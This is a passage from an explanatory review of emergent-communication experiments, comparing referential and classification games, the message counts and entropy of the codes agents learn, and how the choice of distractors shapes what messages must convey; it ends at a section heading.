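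The receiver turns the drawing and each photograph into vectors and picks the photograph whose vector has the highest dot product with the drawing's. Because each photograph is an example of a different class, this is classification by nearest example. If the receiver's encoder gave every photograph of a class the same vector, that vector would act as w_y and the calculation would be the same as in the classification game.

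Ben Zion and colleagues analyse this design mathematically. They call it "classification discrimination", although the candidates are examples and not labels. They assume that the receiver can compute any function, and ask which senders are optimal. Given a message m, the best probability for the candidate from class j turns out to be

P(Y = j | m)

where Y is the class of the sender's input. This is simply the share of inputs with message m that belong to class j. Suppose one message covers all four dog photographs and both photographs of one fox. The receiver should then give the dog candidate a probability of two thirds and the fox candidate one third, whichever dog and fox it has been given. The particular examples drop out of the calculation because every class supplies one in every round, whatever the target is.

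With this receiver, the average loss equals H(Y | M), the uncertainty about the class that remains after reading the message. The optimal senders are therefore the ones whose messages carry the most information about the class. The same argument applies to a receiver that outputs label probabilities directly, provided it can produce any distribution. In theory, then, the two games reward the same protocols.

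Ben Zion and colleagues' formal version makes the match closer than necessary, because it always puts each class's example in the same position. A receiver could then answer by position without using the examples, which would literally make it a classifier. Mihai and Hare shuffled the order, so their receiver had to use the photographs. The theoretical result still holds with shuffling, but only because a receiver that can compute any function can also recognise the class of every photograph, which a real receiver has to learn to do.

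The equivalence also holds for games without broader classes. Ben Zion and colleagues note that if every input in a finite collection has its own label, the game becomes a choice among all the inputs. A stimulus-focused game with every stimulus as a candidate is therefore a classification game with one class per stimulus.

Denamganaï and Walker view a generative game as a choice among all possible outputs, which fits the same scheme if the outputs come from a fixed list. By the same reasoning, a classification game can count as generative or discriminative. Kharitonov and colleagues' receiver produces a label without being given candidates, while Carmeli and colleagues' receiver chooses from a set of labels. If that set always contains every label, this difference does not change the task.

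### What still differs

A label stays the same from round to round but an example changes, so a receiver that chooses among examples can fail even when the message is good. Suppose the message decodes to (1.5, 0.5), as in the earlier example, and the label vectors are (2, 0) for "dog" and (1, 1) for "fox". "Dog" scores 3 and "fox" scores 2, so the receiver chooses correctly every time. In a class-level game, one round might include an unusual dog that the encoder turns into (1, 0.4). This dog scores only 1.7, so the receiver would choose a fox with the vector (1, 1) instead. Training has to make the receiver's encoder robust to such variation, as well as make the message informative.

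Another problem with sampling is that a distractor may share the target's class, which can't happen with labels. With ten equally common classes and nine distractors drawn at random, at least one distractor shares the target's class in 61 percent of rounds. The experimenter can exclude such distractors, as Mihai and Hare did, or count them as correct answers too, which brings the game closer to the concept game in Mu and Goodman's *Emergent Communication of Generalizations* (2021).

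The games also differ in how much the receiver has to perceive. Kharitonov and colleagues' receiver gets only the message, so all the visual learning takes place in the sender. In a class-level game with pictures, the receiver also needs a visual system. If the game trains that system, the receiver learns to give members of a class similar vectors, much as networks do under the contrastive losses used in image recognition.

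Carmeli and colleagues' classification game lies somewhere in between. Each of the 77 classes has a meaningful name, and the receiver encodes its candidates with a language model, so it apparently computes its label vectors from the text of the names. A name used this way is hard to distinguish from a short description. Evtimova and colleagues' object-focused game, which has one description per species, therefore also meets the definition of a classification game, and the paper calls part of its training objective the "classification loss".

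How the receiver represents classes determines whether it can handle new ones. A receiver that has learned one vector each for dogs, foxes and trucks cannot choose "boat", but one that encodes examples or descriptions can at least be given a boat as a candidate. Evtimova and colleagues could therefore test their networks on ten unseen mammals by adding ten descriptions. Carmeli and colleagues tested their classification game on new sentences but with the same 77 classes, so their results don't show whether the receiver could have used the name of a new class.

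Handling new classes takes a flexible sender as well as a flexible receiver. A sender with exactly three messages, for dogs, foxes and trucks, has nothing suitable to send when it sees a boat. Its messages have to convey properties that the receiver can recognise in an unfamiliar example, such as having a hull. The smallest code that wins every round with the training classes therefore works poorly with new ones.

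Finally, the games differ in where their categories come from. A stimulus-focused game needs no labels. For an object-focused game, the experimenter has to know which views show the same object, but a simulator or a moving camera can supply this without anyone naming the object. Class-level games and classification games both require someone to decide what counts as a class.

In a classification game, "dog" is the same answer in every round, so the receiver gets direct evidence that two rounds involved the same class. In a class-level referential game with shuffled candidates, the receiver learns only which photograph matched the message in each round, and has to infer that the dogs from different rounds belong to the same class.

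Neither arrangement guarantees that the categories are sensible. Kharitonov and colleagues could vary how much the receiver needed to know by putting the same images into 2 classes or 100. Ben Zion and colleagues conclude that optimal messages will reflect meaningful properties of the inputs if the labels do. If an experimenter put half the dogs and half the trucks in one class, the optimal messages would follow that division.

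## How many messages each game needs, and how many agents use

A code with one message per class is enough for perfect play in a classification game. In a stimulus-focused game the same code sometimes fails, because a distractor can share the target's class. This happens more often with more candidates, and hardly ever with only two.

### The best score a code can reach

Suppose the sender sees only the target and sends message i for a share pᵢ of all stimuli. The experimenter draws n candidates at random from a large collection and makes one the target. The receiver can rule out every candidate for which the sender would have sent a different message, but it can only guess among the rest.

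If the sender uses d different messages for the n candidates, the receiver's best strategy is to pick one candidate for each message. It then wins whenever the target is one of those d candidates, which has probability d/n. For example, if the candidates are two dogs and a truck and the sender names only the class, the receiver wins two rounds in three on average.

At least one of the n candidates has message i with probability 1 − (1 − pᵢ)ⁿ. Adding up these probabilities gives the expected value of d, and dividing by n gives the best possible accuracy:

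accuracy = (1/n) Σᵢ [1 − (1 − pᵢ)ⁿ]

If the sender uses M messages equally often, this becomes

accuracy = (M/n) [1 − (1 − 1/M)ⁿ]

Uneven use always lowers the result, so the second formula is a ceiling for any code with M messages.

| Equally used messages | 2 candidates | 10 candidates | 77 candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 75% | 20% | 2.6% |
| 10 | 95% | 65% | 13% |
| 77 | 99.4% | 94% | 63% |
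| 1,000 | 99.95% | 99.6% | 96% |

In a collection with 77 equally common classes, a sender that named only the class would get the scores in the row for 77 messages. With two candidates it would win 99.4 percent of rounds, so describing every stimulus perfectly could add only 0.6 percentage points. With 77 candidates it would win about 63 percent. An easy referential game therefore can't show whether the agents convey more than the class.

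The formula does not hold if the sender also sees the distractors. Seeing them let the two-symbol sender in the 2016 photograph experiment win 99 percent of rounds, above the formula's maximum of 75 percent.

In a 2018 experiment by Lazaridou and colleagues, the sender saw only the target, one of 363 everyday concepts given as lists of attributes, and the receiver chose among five candidates. When messages could have at most two symbols, the agents used only 31 different messages, or one for about every 12 concepts. They still won 92.0 percent of rounds, close to the predicted ceiling of about 94 percent. With longer messages, they used 293 or 355 different ones and won 98.2 or 98.5 percent of rounds, so using at least nine times as many messages added only about six points. Lazaridou and colleagues suggest that agents keep ambiguous codes because they already win most rounds with them and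 better codes are hard to find.

Zhang (2024) argues in *A Combinatorial Approach to Neural Emergent Communication* that sampling images at random makes most rounds solvable with one or two symbols. With 10,000 equally common categories, at least two of 128 random images would share a category in about 55 percent of rounds, but a distractor would share the target's category in only about 1 percent. As evidence, Zhang notes that Havrylov and Titov's agents won about 60 percent of rounds with one-symbol messages.

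However, that result doesn't show that the symbols named categories. The photographs came from a collection with 80 labelled object categories, and a code that sorted them into 80 equal groups would win only 50 percent of rounds against 127 distractors. Winning 60 percent takes at least about 113 different symbols. The agents had a vocabulary of 10,000, so the symbols they used could have stood for almost anything.

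### The same sentences in both games

Carmeli and colleagues used the Banking77 sentences in both a referential game and a classification game. In both, they trained the agents with 76 wrong candidates per round and tested them with 2 to 77 candidates. They compared one-word and six-word messages. Each quantized word held 100 symbols, or ten in the six-word classification game, while each Gumbel-softmax word held one.

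| Messages | Referential, 2 candidates | Referential, 77 candidates | Classification, 2 candidates | Classification, 77 candidates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantized, six words | 100% | 98.9% | 99.3% | 92.0% |
| Quantized, one word | 99.9% | 94.5% | 99.3% | 92.5% |
| Gumbel-softmax, six words | 81.4% | 6.8% | 94.1% | 46.0% |
| Gumbel-softmax, one word | 67.3% | 3.5% | 96.0% | 25.8% |

The quantized referential score of 98.9 percent is far above the 63 percent that class names could achieve, or about 65 percent after accounting for the 77 candidates being drawn from a test set of only about 1,000 different sentences. So the messages must have distinguished between sentences of the same class. The perfect score with two candidates could not have shown this. Training rewarded such distinctions, because at least one of 76 random distractors shares the target's class in about 63 percent of rounds.

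The quantized messages did worse in the classification game, scoring 92.0 percent, but unrounded messages scored the same, so rounding doesn't seem to be the cause. The remaining errors probably come from the difficulty of classifying the queries, since ordinary classifiers did about equally well on them.

The two games are harder to compare because Carmeli and colleagues set them up differently. To get the best possible results in the classification game, they fine-tuned the language model that encodes the sentences instead of freezing it as they did in the referential game. They also tuned the Gumbel-softmax channel separately for each game, which gave the six-word version an alphabet of 100 symbols in one game and ten in the other. Some of the gap between 6.8 and 46.0 percent may therefore come from the encoder or the channel settings rather than the games themselves, so it is safer to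 compare methods within one game.

### Too few messages, or messages that fail

A score can be low because the channel allows too few messages, the sender uses only a few of those available, or the receiver doesn't learn what they mean. The ceilings help separate these causes for Gumbel-softmax with 77 candidates. The ceiling is simpler in the classification game because the receiver can choose only one label for each message. If the 77 classes are equally common, a sender with 20 messages can win at most 20/77 of the rounds.

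| Gumbel-softmax messages | Ceiling if the sender used the whole channel | Different messages used | Ceiling for that number | Actual accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Referential, one word | 70% | 8 | 10% | 3.5% |
| Referential, six words | Nearly 100% | 116 | 73% | 6.8% |
| Classification, one word | 100% | 20 | 26% | 25.8% |
| Classification, six words | 100% | 125 | 100% | 46.0% |

In the one-word classification game, the sender learned to use only 20 of the 100 available words, although there were enough to give each of the 77 classes its own. The receiver did almost as well as is possible with 20 messages. The same system won 96.0 percent of rounds with two candidates, so that easier test alone would not have shown that most classes had no message of their own.

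The six-word referential game went wrong in another way. With 116 messages, the agents could have won up to 73 percent of rounds, but they won 6.8 percent. Either the receiver didn't learn to interpret the messages, or the sender used them very unevenly, or both. For example, if one message covered 90 percent of the sentences and the other 115 shared the rest, the agents could win at most 11 percent of rounds. Carmeli and colleagues report how many different messages the sender used but not how often it used each one, so their results don't show how much each problem contributed.

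In the referential game, quantized senders used a different message for each of the 1,001 test sentences. In the classification game, 77 messages would be enough, but the senders used 1,042 for 1,042 sentences when messages were one word long, and 1,035 when they were six words long. When Carmeli and colleagues limited the message to one word of ten binary symbols, the sender used only about 200 different messages and accuracy was still 91 percent.

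Most of the extra messages probably gave the receiver no useful information. Two sentences share a quantized message only if all 100 numbers in their vectors round to the same levels. A slight difference in one number can create a new message, but the receiver can decode it into almost the same vector and pick the same label. The test sentences were new and nearly all had their own message, so the receiver must have interpreted many messages it had never seen in training. Counting distinct messages can therefore greatly overstate how many meanings a code has.

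### Message entropy in Kharitonov and colleagues' games

A count also gives a message that the sender uses once the same weight as one it uses all the time. Entropy takes frequency into account:

H = −Σᵢ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

A code with M equally used messages has an entropy of log₂ M bits, and uneven use lowers it. The uneven code with 116 messages described above has an entropy of 1.2 bits, compared with 6.9 bits if the sender used all 116 equally.

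Perfect play with N equally common classes takes at least log₂ N bits, or 6.3 bits for 77 classes. In Carmeli and colleagues' one-word classification game, the quantized messages had an entropy of 10.0 bits on the test set, the maximum possible for its 1,042 sentences. In 2020, by contrast, Kharitonov and colleagues had found entropy close to the minimum needed.

In the game with two-digit images, the vocabulary of 1,024 symbols let a message carry up to 10 bits. The minimum needed to identify the class ranged from 1 bit with two classes to 6.6 bits with 100. In successful runs, message entropy rose with the number of classes but stayed near the minimum. So when the receiver only needed to know which of two classes an image belonged to, the sender didn't also transmit the digits.

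In a second game, the sender saw a number from 0 to 255, written as eight bits. The receiver had to output the whole number but already had the last k bits, so a message needed to supply only the other 8 − k. Message entropy again stayed close to this minimum, whether training used Gumbel-softmax, REINFORCE or a hybrid that samples the message but trains the receiver by ordinary gradient descent.

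The exception was when the receiver already had all eight bits. The minimum was zero, but the messages still contained considerable information about the number. When Kharitonov and colleagues shuffled the messages between rounds, accuracy hardly changed, which showed that the receiver was ignoring them. They concluded that there is no pressure to simplify messages when the agents aren't communicating.

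In the successful runs that the researchers followed through training, entropy generally fell towards the minimum if it started above it and rose if it started below. They attribute this to the difficulty of coordination, because both networks have to agree on every additional message. Lower Gumbel-softmax temperatures also consistently gave lower entropy.

The researchers analysed only runs that reached 98 percent validation accuracy in the image game or 99 percent training accuracy in the number game. About 80 percent of the image runs with Gumbel-softmax succeeded, but only about 20 percent of the number runs with REINFORCE did. This selection excludes runs with too little entropy to solve the task, so the informative finding is that the remaining runs used little more entropy than the task required.

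Kharitonov and colleagues also concluded that researchers should not expect agents in referential games to develop a richer code than the simplest one that wins the game. Naming one of 500 categories takes about nine bits, but telling two photographs apart by their brightness takes far fewer, so agents under pressure to keep their code simple have no reason to name the categories.

### Memorised labels and altered images

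A channel that carries little extra information might also make the agents harder to mislead. To test this, Kharitonov and colleagues trained agents on the ten-class image game with random labels, which networks can fit only by memorising the images. Networks joined without a discrete channel memorised nearly all of the labels within 150 passes through the data. With Gumbel-softmax at a temperature of 10, training accuracy reached 80 percent within 200 passes. At a temperature of 1, it stayed well below 20 percent.

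When only half the labels were random, all the systems first learned the correct labels and scored about 97 percent on the test images. With more training, most began to memorise the wrong labels, and their test accuracy fell. The pair with a temperature of 1 didn't memorise them, and its test accuracy stayed high.

In a further control, the researchers added a large layer either to the sender, just before the channel, or to the receiver, just after it. At the higher temperature, the two versions memorised random labels about equally well. At the lower temperature, the layer helped much more in the sender, which suggests that the channel kept the details needed for memorising from reaching the receiver.

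Low temperatures also protected the agents against adversarial examples, which are images altered slightly in the direction that most increases the loss. Accuracy fell least at 0.1, the lowest temperature tested. The result was nearly the same when the researchers computed the alterations without the channel's random noise, so the noise wasn't protecting the agents simply by making the alterations harder to compute. They think the protection comes from the well-separated categories that the agents form during training.

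### Why the two studies differ

The different results probably come more from the channels than from the games. In Kharitonov and colleagues' main experiments, a message is a single symbol and the symbols have no built-in similarity, so the receiver has to learn each one separately. A second symbol for the same class gives the receiver more to learn without improving accuracy. Quantized messages that differ in one position out of 100 are already similar, so the receiver can treat them alike without learning each one.

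Noise may also matter. The random noise in Gumbel-softmax training makes small distinctions between messages unreliable, and Carmeli and colleagues' quantized channel has no such noise. Kharitonov and colleagues found that networks with a noiseless softmax channel memorised random labels as readily as networks with no discrete channel. This suggests that noise is important, although the test measured memorisation rather than message entropy.

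*VQEL* (2025), which proposes a different kind of discrete channel, criticises Carmeli and colleagues for training with continuous messages and making them discrete only afterwards. This is true of their main results, but they also trained with rounding in place and got nearly the same accuracy. The gradient ignored the rounding step, so training still did not directly push the sender to merge similar messages.

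The size of the channel also explains some of the difference. A word of ten binary symbols allows 1,024 messages, the same number as Kharitonov and colleagues' vocabulary. With this channel, Carmeli and colleagues' sender used about 200 messages for 77 classes. The entropy of its messages was therefore at most 7.6 bits, against a minimum of 6.3, which is much closer to the 2020 results. Kharitonov and colleagues also found that entropy was further from the minimum when longer messages or larger alphabets allowed more messages.

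The two studies treated unsuccessful training differently. Carmeli and colleagues' one-word Gumbel-softmax sender used 20 messages for 77 classes, too few to win reliably. Such a run would have failed Kharitonov and colleagues' accuracy test and been excluded from their analysis. The quantized system, with 92 percent accuracy, would also have failed, because bank queries are harder to classify than digits. Together, the studies suggest that Gumbel-softmax keeps entropy low and sometimes pushes it below what the task needs.

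### Later evidence on message counts and entropy

*CtD* (Carmeli, Meir and Belinkov, 2026) compared the methods again on tasks with a known number of concepts, such as colours and shapes. The sender had about as many words available as there were concepts. On average, Gumbel-softmax senders used 0.66 words per concept and quantized senders used 1.21. A codebook, which replaces the sender's output with the nearest vector in a learned list, gave almost exactly one word per concept on most datasets.

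Depending on how they are trained, two systems can solve the same task equally well with different numbers of messages. In a game with ten digits and 20 available words, a standard codebook used only ten of the words. Another version kept resetting words that the sender rarely used, so that the sender would use them again. Both scored 99.9 percent, but about a third of the second version's word uses were paraphrases, meaning extra words for a digit that already had one.

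The number of messages also depends on how many examples the sender sees. With images of two digits and 15 labels in the test set, a codebook sender that saw 20 examples of the same label at once used 32 messages, while one that saw a single example used 72. With everyday photographs and 26 labels, the numbers were 97 and 322. A likely reason is that the sender averages its examples, which cancels out details that belong to only one picture.

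Boldt and Mortensen's large search over game settings gives mixed support for the idea that entropy is minimised. In the abstract of *Searching for the Most Human-like Emergent Language*, they say their results corroborate earlier findings of entropy minimisation. But their main evidence is about how a code's entropy relates to how well training on it prepares a language model for human languages. They found a correlation of 0.57 between entropy and success in the game across 411 randomly chosen settings, but wrote that they would not call this any strict sort of entropy minimisation and that the question needs more research.

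Their test also differs from the 2020 one in that it measured the entropy of individual symbols rather than whole messages and included unsuccessful runs. Including those runs should produce some positive correlation, because agents can't win with a code that has too little entropy.

Explicitly penalising long messages can reduce entropy further. In *The emergence of numerical representations in communicating artificial agents* (2026), agents communicated about quantities. The penalty shortened their messages and lowered the entropy of the mapping between quantities and messages, with minimal loss of accuracy. Before the penalty, the agents had used a more complicated code than the task required.

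## How the choice of distractors decides what a message must say

Suppose the target is a photograph of a beagle and the receiver has ten candidates. The nine distractors could be vehicles, mammals of other species, or other beagles. If the receiver guesses among all the candidates that fit the message, its success rate depends on the distractors as follows.

| Distractors | "Animal" | "Beagle" | A full description of the photograph |
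|---|---|---|---|
| Nine vehicles | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Nine other mammals | 10% | 100% | 100% |
| Nine other beagles | 10% | 10% | 100% |

If the target is a beagle and the distractors are vehicles or other mammals, the class name is enough to identify the target, so the networks can win the referential game in the same way as a classification game. The class name is useless when the distractors are also beagles. A sender that sees only the target gets no information about the distractors in a given round, so its messages have to suit those the experimenter usually supplies. Denamganaï accordingly lists the distribution of distractors among the features that define a referential game.

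### From one extreme to the other

Let q be the probability that a distractor belongs to the target's class. The formula for the best possible accuracy still applies to a sender that names only the class, with q in place of 1/M. With ten candidates it gives these ceilings:

| Probability that a distractor shares the target's class | Best success rate for class names |
|---|---|
| 0 | 100% |
| 1 in 80 | 95% |
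| 1 in 10 | 65% |
| 1 in 2 | 20% |
| 1 | 10% |

Random sampling falls between the extremes, and where it falls depends on the labels. With 80 equally common classes, q is 1 in 80, and a sender that names only the class loses about one round in 20. If the same photographs have just two labels, "animal" and "vehicle", q is 1 in 2, and that sender loses four rounds in five.

Choosing distractors to suit the target can also let the receiver find the target without reading the message. If the distractors always come from one group and the target from another, as with the beagle among vehicles, the receiver can pick the odd one out. Drawing each distractor from a different class avoids this, because then no candidate stands out.

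### Distractors that appear alongside the target

Most experiments draw distractors uniformly at random, which rarely produces the comparisons people face. A goat is more likely to be near sheep and cows than near a bicycle or an aubergine. In 2018, Lazaridou and colleagues replaced the random distractors in their five-candidate game with objects that often appear with the target in photograph captions.

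The new distractors made the game easier at first and harder later. Shortly after training began, the agents won up to 40 percent of rounds, twice the chance rate, apparently because the receiver had learned to guess among the candidates that fitted the topic. After that, they improved more slowly than agents trained with random distractors. Lazaridou and colleagues suggest that the agents got stuck on this guessing strategy, and that the game was also harder because objects that appear together tend to have similar attributes.

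The distractors also affected which objects shared a message. Lazaridou and colleagues measured the similarity of objects that shared a message on a scale from 0 (no attributes in common) to 1 (identical attributes). With random distractors, the median similarity was 0.26 when messages had at most two symbols and 0.43 when they had at most five. With distractors that appear alongside the target, the medians were 0.15 and 0.17.

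A likely explanation is that a sender can't use one word for both goats and sheep if the receiver often has to choose between them, but it can use one word for goats and something that seldom appears near them. English speakers can use "bat" for both the animal and the club that hits a ball for a similar reason. So the more realistic distractors made the agents' ambiguous words less like categories.

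### Features that rarely tell candidates apart

Dessí, Crepaldi and colleagues (2019), in *Focus on What's Informative and Ignore What's not*, changed how much one feature varied among the objects. Objects had five features with four possible values each, giving 1,024 combinations. The sender described the target with one symbol from a vocabulary of 1,100, and the receiver chose between the target and one distractor.

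When all values were equally common, the agents won 98.6 percent of rounds with about 50 symbols. In each run, the symbols depended mainly on three of the five features, and which three varied from run to run. Three are enough for a high score because two random objects agree on all three only about 1.5 percent of the time.

In a second version, one feature had the same value in 75 percent of objects, so two random objects differed on it only 41 percent of the time, compared with 75 percent for each of the other features. The agents almost stopped describing that feature. Dessí and colleagues measured mutual information, the number of bits a symbol reveals about a feature. For the skewed feature, it was 0.07 bits out of a possible 1.15, down from 0.62 out of 2 when the feature's values were equally common. For the other four features, the average rose from about 0.6 bits to between 0.76 and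 0.84, and accuracy stayed at 98.5 percent.

The results are averages over about 1,000 runs of each version, so a few lucky starts are unlikely to explain them. They also fit Kharitonov and colleagues' finding that codes tend to be hardly more complex than the task requires. If nearly every candidate has four legs, mentioning the beagle's legs seldom helps the receiver.

### The number and variety of candidates

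In *Expressivity of Emergent Languages is a Trade-off between Contextual Complexity and Unpredictability*, Guo, Ren and colleagues (2021) trained agents on games with between 2 and 10,000 candidates. The objects had four attributes with ten values each, so the largest game used every possible object as a candidate in every round.

Guo and colleagues argue that adding candidates increases complexity, the chance that some distractor closely resembles the target. But it also reduces unpredictability, the share of a target's candidates that are new the next time the target comes up. They illustrate unpredictability with a striped T-shirt as the target. "T-shirt" is always enough if the distractors are always cups, but if they occasionally include a plain T-shirt, the speaker learns that "striped T-shirt" is safer. For their objects, the two quantities are as follows.

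| Candidates | Chance that a distractor differs from the target in only one attribute | Share of candidates that are new next time |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.4% | Nearly 100% |
| 10 | 3% | 99.9% |
| 100 | 30% | 99% |
| 1,000 | 98% | 90% |
| 5,000 | Nearly 100% | 50% |
| 10,000 | 100% | 0% |

To compare the resulting codes, Guo and colleagues recorded the trained sender's message for every object. They taught 90 percent of these messages to new receivers, which played games of various sizes, and tested the receivers on the remaining 10 percent. When the original agents had trained with fixed candidate sets, larger sets produced codes that transferred better. Codes from games with changing sets transferred even better at every size.

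With changing sets, the best codes came from games with 1,000 to 5,000 candidates, whichever game the new receivers had to play. Codes from games with 7,500 or 10,000 candidates were worse, but still better than codes from games with 100 or fewer. This fits the table, since a set of 1,000 candidates almost always includes a near-copy of the target, and adding more mainly reduces variety.

However, the number of candidates was also the batch size, so larger games meant fewer updates per pass through the data. This probably doesn't fully explain the decline, because the codes from fixed sets kept improving up to 10,000.

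The choice of distractors also matters at test time. Omoto and Taniguchi (2026) point out in *EmCom-Diffusion* that the same messages and receiver can get very different success rates depending on how many distractors there are and whether they look like the target.

### From random to same-category distractors

Levy, Paradise and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Translation of Emergent Communication*, varied the similarity of the distractors and kept their number at nine. They used MSCOCO, a collection of everyday photographs labelled with 80 object categories in 12 broader groups. For a photograph of a giraffe, their four games drew distractors as follows:

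- **Random:** any photographs from the collection.
- **Inter-category:** one photograph from each of nine other categories.
- **Supercategory:** photographs from the same broad group, such as one of a cow.
- **Category:** other photographs with giraffes in them.

Levy and colleagues then tried to translate the messages into English. They trained a translation system on separate collections of messages and English captions, without indicating which messages and captions belonged together. They scored the translations with BLEU, which measures, on a scale from 0 to 100, how much a translation's word sequences overlap with those in human captions.

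| Distractors | Accuracy with ten candidates | Share of symbols used | Message entropy | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 80.2% | 68.3% | 7.8 | 6.9 |
| Inter-category | 78.4% | 66.3% | 7.7 | 9.2 |
| Supercategory | 77.4% | 73.1% | 9.3 | 6.1 |
| Category | 70.5% | 56.0% | 6.8 | 7.4 |

All the translations were poor, but messages from untrained agents scored only 0.07. The same system scored 5.65 on Chinese captions, even though it had fewer of them. The inter-category game produced the most translatable code. Levy and colleagues suspect this is because its distractors come from many categories, which makes messages about objects useful. The entropy figures are less certain, because the averages for the random, inter-category and supercategory games differ by less than their margins of error.

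In the category game, the agents used the fewest symbols and had the lowest entropy. Levy and colleagues had predicted, in line with Guo and colleagues' work, that the very similar distractors would lead to more detailed messages. They suggest that the agents relied on low-level features such as the camera angle, the background and the size of the object. They didn't test this directly, but it could explain the difference between the two studies. Guo and colleagues' objects had only four attributes, so telling similar objects apart required naming more attributes. Photographs differ in many other ways, and a few of these differences may be enough to tell them apart.

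The low-level explanation fits less well with the translations from the category game, which were the second best. One reason may be that MSCOCO photographs usually contain several objects. If the target shows a person on a skateboard, a "same-category" distractor might show a person beside a bus. The word "skateboard" then identifies the target, even though "person" does not. The background can also help identify the target, since captions often mention a field or a street. The category game is therefore only an approximation of picking out one beagle among other beagles.

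Samiei and colleagues come closer, because they used ImageNet, where each photograph has one label. They trained three types of agent with 31 random distractors. The agents won 73.5 to 89.7 percent of rounds when the test distractors were also random, but only 30.9 to 42.7 percent when all the candidates came from one class.

The lower scores are still far above the few percent that agents could reach by sending only the class name. With ImageNet's 1,000 classes, only about 3 percent of training rounds would have included another image from the target's class. So agents can learn to send some detail that distinguishes images within a class even when training rarely requires it, though here they did not send enough for a test that required it in every round.

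### When the sender sees the distractors

A sender that also sees the distractors can succeed with fewer messages, as the 2016 photograph experiment showed. Guo and colleagues overlooked this when they wrote that 40 messages, one for each attribute value, would be optimal for their game with two candidates, and they were puzzled that their agents used more than 2,000. Forty messages are enough if the sender sees both objects, because it can always name a value of the target that the distractor lacks. But their sender saw only the target, so with 40 messages it could have won at most about 98.8 percent of rounds.

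*Cultural Evolution Drives the Emergence of Conventions in Neural Emergent Communication*, by Toquebiau, Botoko Ekila and colleagues (2026), builds this kind of adaptation into the speaker. Two agents see the same scene, and the speaker refers to one item with a single symbol. The speaker scores each symbol by how well it fits the target minus, roughly, how well it fits the best-matching distractor, and tends to choose symbols with high scores.

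Suppose one symbol fits most animals and another fits things with floppy ears. The numbers below are invented.

| Symbol | Fit to beagle (target) | Fit to fox | Fit to truck | Score beside a fox | Score beside a truck |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (animals) | 3 | 2.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 3 |
| B (floppy ears) | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 |

When the target is the same photograph of a beagle, the speaker would favour symbol A if the distractor is a truck and symbol B if it is a fox. An outsider therefore can't work out what a symbol means by looking only at the targets. A symbol may also come to mean a comparison, such as "the darker one", which doesn't describe any photograph on its own.

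Toquebiau and colleagues trained groups of ten agents that took turns as speaker and listener. With ten random MSCOCO photographs per scene, the agents won 96.5 percent of rounds, and about 33 symbols accounted for 95 percent of their messages. Speakers that saw only the target could have won at most about 88 percent of rounds using symbols with the same frequencies, so these agents must have used the distractors when choosing symbols.

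In a further test, senders chose the symbol that best fitted the target and ignored the distractors. Success on MSCOCO dropped to 9.7 percent, no better than guessing. Most of this drop must come from a failure to learn, because with 100 symbols a sender that saw only the target could in principle have won nearly 96 percent of rounds. The result therefore doesn't show that a sender has to see the distractors. Toquebiau and colleagues also point out that including the distractors in the calculation gives the agents more to learn from in each round. The drop was smaller with fewer candidates, from 99.1 to 85.5 percent with three colours and from 99.6 to 82.2 percent with two photographs.

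Samiei and colleagues' results help separate knowing the actual distractors from knowing what kind of distractors to expect. One of their senders had trained by playing the game with itself, so it had a module for reading its own messages. Before each harder round, it adjusted the part that writes messages until the reading module could distinguish the target from the distractors. The receiver did not change.

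On ImageNet, adjusting to the candidates in each round raised accuracy from 43.9 to 71.1 percent. Adjusting to the harder photographs in general, without seeing the round's candidates, raised it to 69.4 percent, so knowing the kind of distractor gave nearly all the benefit. The actual candidates mattered more on groups of similar MSCOCO photographs, where accuracy rose from 50.4 percent to 66.5 percent with them and to 57.9 percent without them. Both versions are slow, taking about 40 times as long per ImageNet photograph as sending an ordinary message.

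### Crowded scenes

A sender that sees the distractors doesn't necessarily learn to describe how the target differs from them. Künkele and Dobnik (2025), in *Learning to Refer*, used computer-generated scenes of coloured shapes. The sender got a separate picture of each object, with the target first, and the receiver had to mark the target's position in the whole scene. In scenes with one or four distractors, any attributes they shared with the target were random. In the most crowded scenes, six to nine distractors all had the target's shape and size, so only its colour identified it.

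Künkele and Dobnik measured how much probability the receiver assigned to the target's area. They tested many combinations of vocabulary size and message length, and compared the results with a baseline that used random messages.

| Distractors | Random messages | Best trained pair | Listed settings that clearly beat the baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 62% | 96% | 17 of 20 |
| 4 | 50% | 84% | 5 of 20 |
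| 6 to 9 | 42% | 68% | 2 of 20 |

The most crowded scenes were the hardest even though they needed the simplest message, a single colour. But when Künkele and Dobnik trained the receiver on English descriptions instead, it put 92 to 95 percent of its probability on the right area in all three types of scene. The main difficulty in the crowded scenes therefore seems to have been agreeing on a code.

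When the sender was trained separately to produce the shortest sufficient English description, it was exactly right 99 percent of the time with one distractor but only 69 percent of the time with four. Most of its mistakes involved size, possibly because it received each object as a separate picture, which makes relative size harder to judge.

The baseline scores are also surprisingly high. Random guessing would give the target a probability of about 20 percent when there are four distractors, and less in the most crowded scenes. The baseline may score higher partly because the target was always unique while distractors could duplicate one another, so the receiver could again look for the odd one out.

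### Why human categories are not guaranteed

Easy distractors let agents succeed with general words, but these need not be the words people use. If the beagle is on grass and the vehicles are on roads, a message meaning "green" works as reliably as one meaning "animal". Even when each distractor comes from a different category, the agents' words may match human categories only loosely. Levy and colleagues examined the messages from their inter-category game, using photographs that showed only one kind of object. For 67 percent of the messages, more than half of the photographs with that message belonged to a single broad group, such as animals. For only 23 percent did one group account for more than 90 percent of the photographs.

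Hard distractors force the sender to give detail, but they remove the reason to mention the class. Toquebiau and colleagues' agents also played with photographs of celebrities, where a word for "face" would never help because every candidate is a face. Their symbols picked out combinations of features rather than single features. The agents tended to use one symbol for smiling, young, blond people and another for grey-haired men who were not young.

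Distractors from similar but different classes, like the other mammals in the beagle example, make information about the class most useful. Class names are then enough to win, but a code that identifies each photograph by its low-level details would also win every round. No choice of distractors can make class names necessary as long as the sender's own photograph is among the candidates.

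## Whether agents shown different pictures of one thing learn its category

An experimenter can make class information necessary by showing the sender and receiver different photographs from the target's class. Lazaridou and colleagues tried this in a second version of their 2016 photograph game. If the target was a dog, the sender might see a Chihuahua and the receiver a Boston terrier. They also saw different photographs of the distractor's class.

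They explained the change in terms of common knowledge, which in game theory means facts that everyone knows, that everyone knows everyone knows, and so on. Players can coordinate only on such facts. Using different photographs removes details like the lighting from the agents' common knowledge, so they have to coordinate on something the two dogs share.

### Did the symbols become more like categories?

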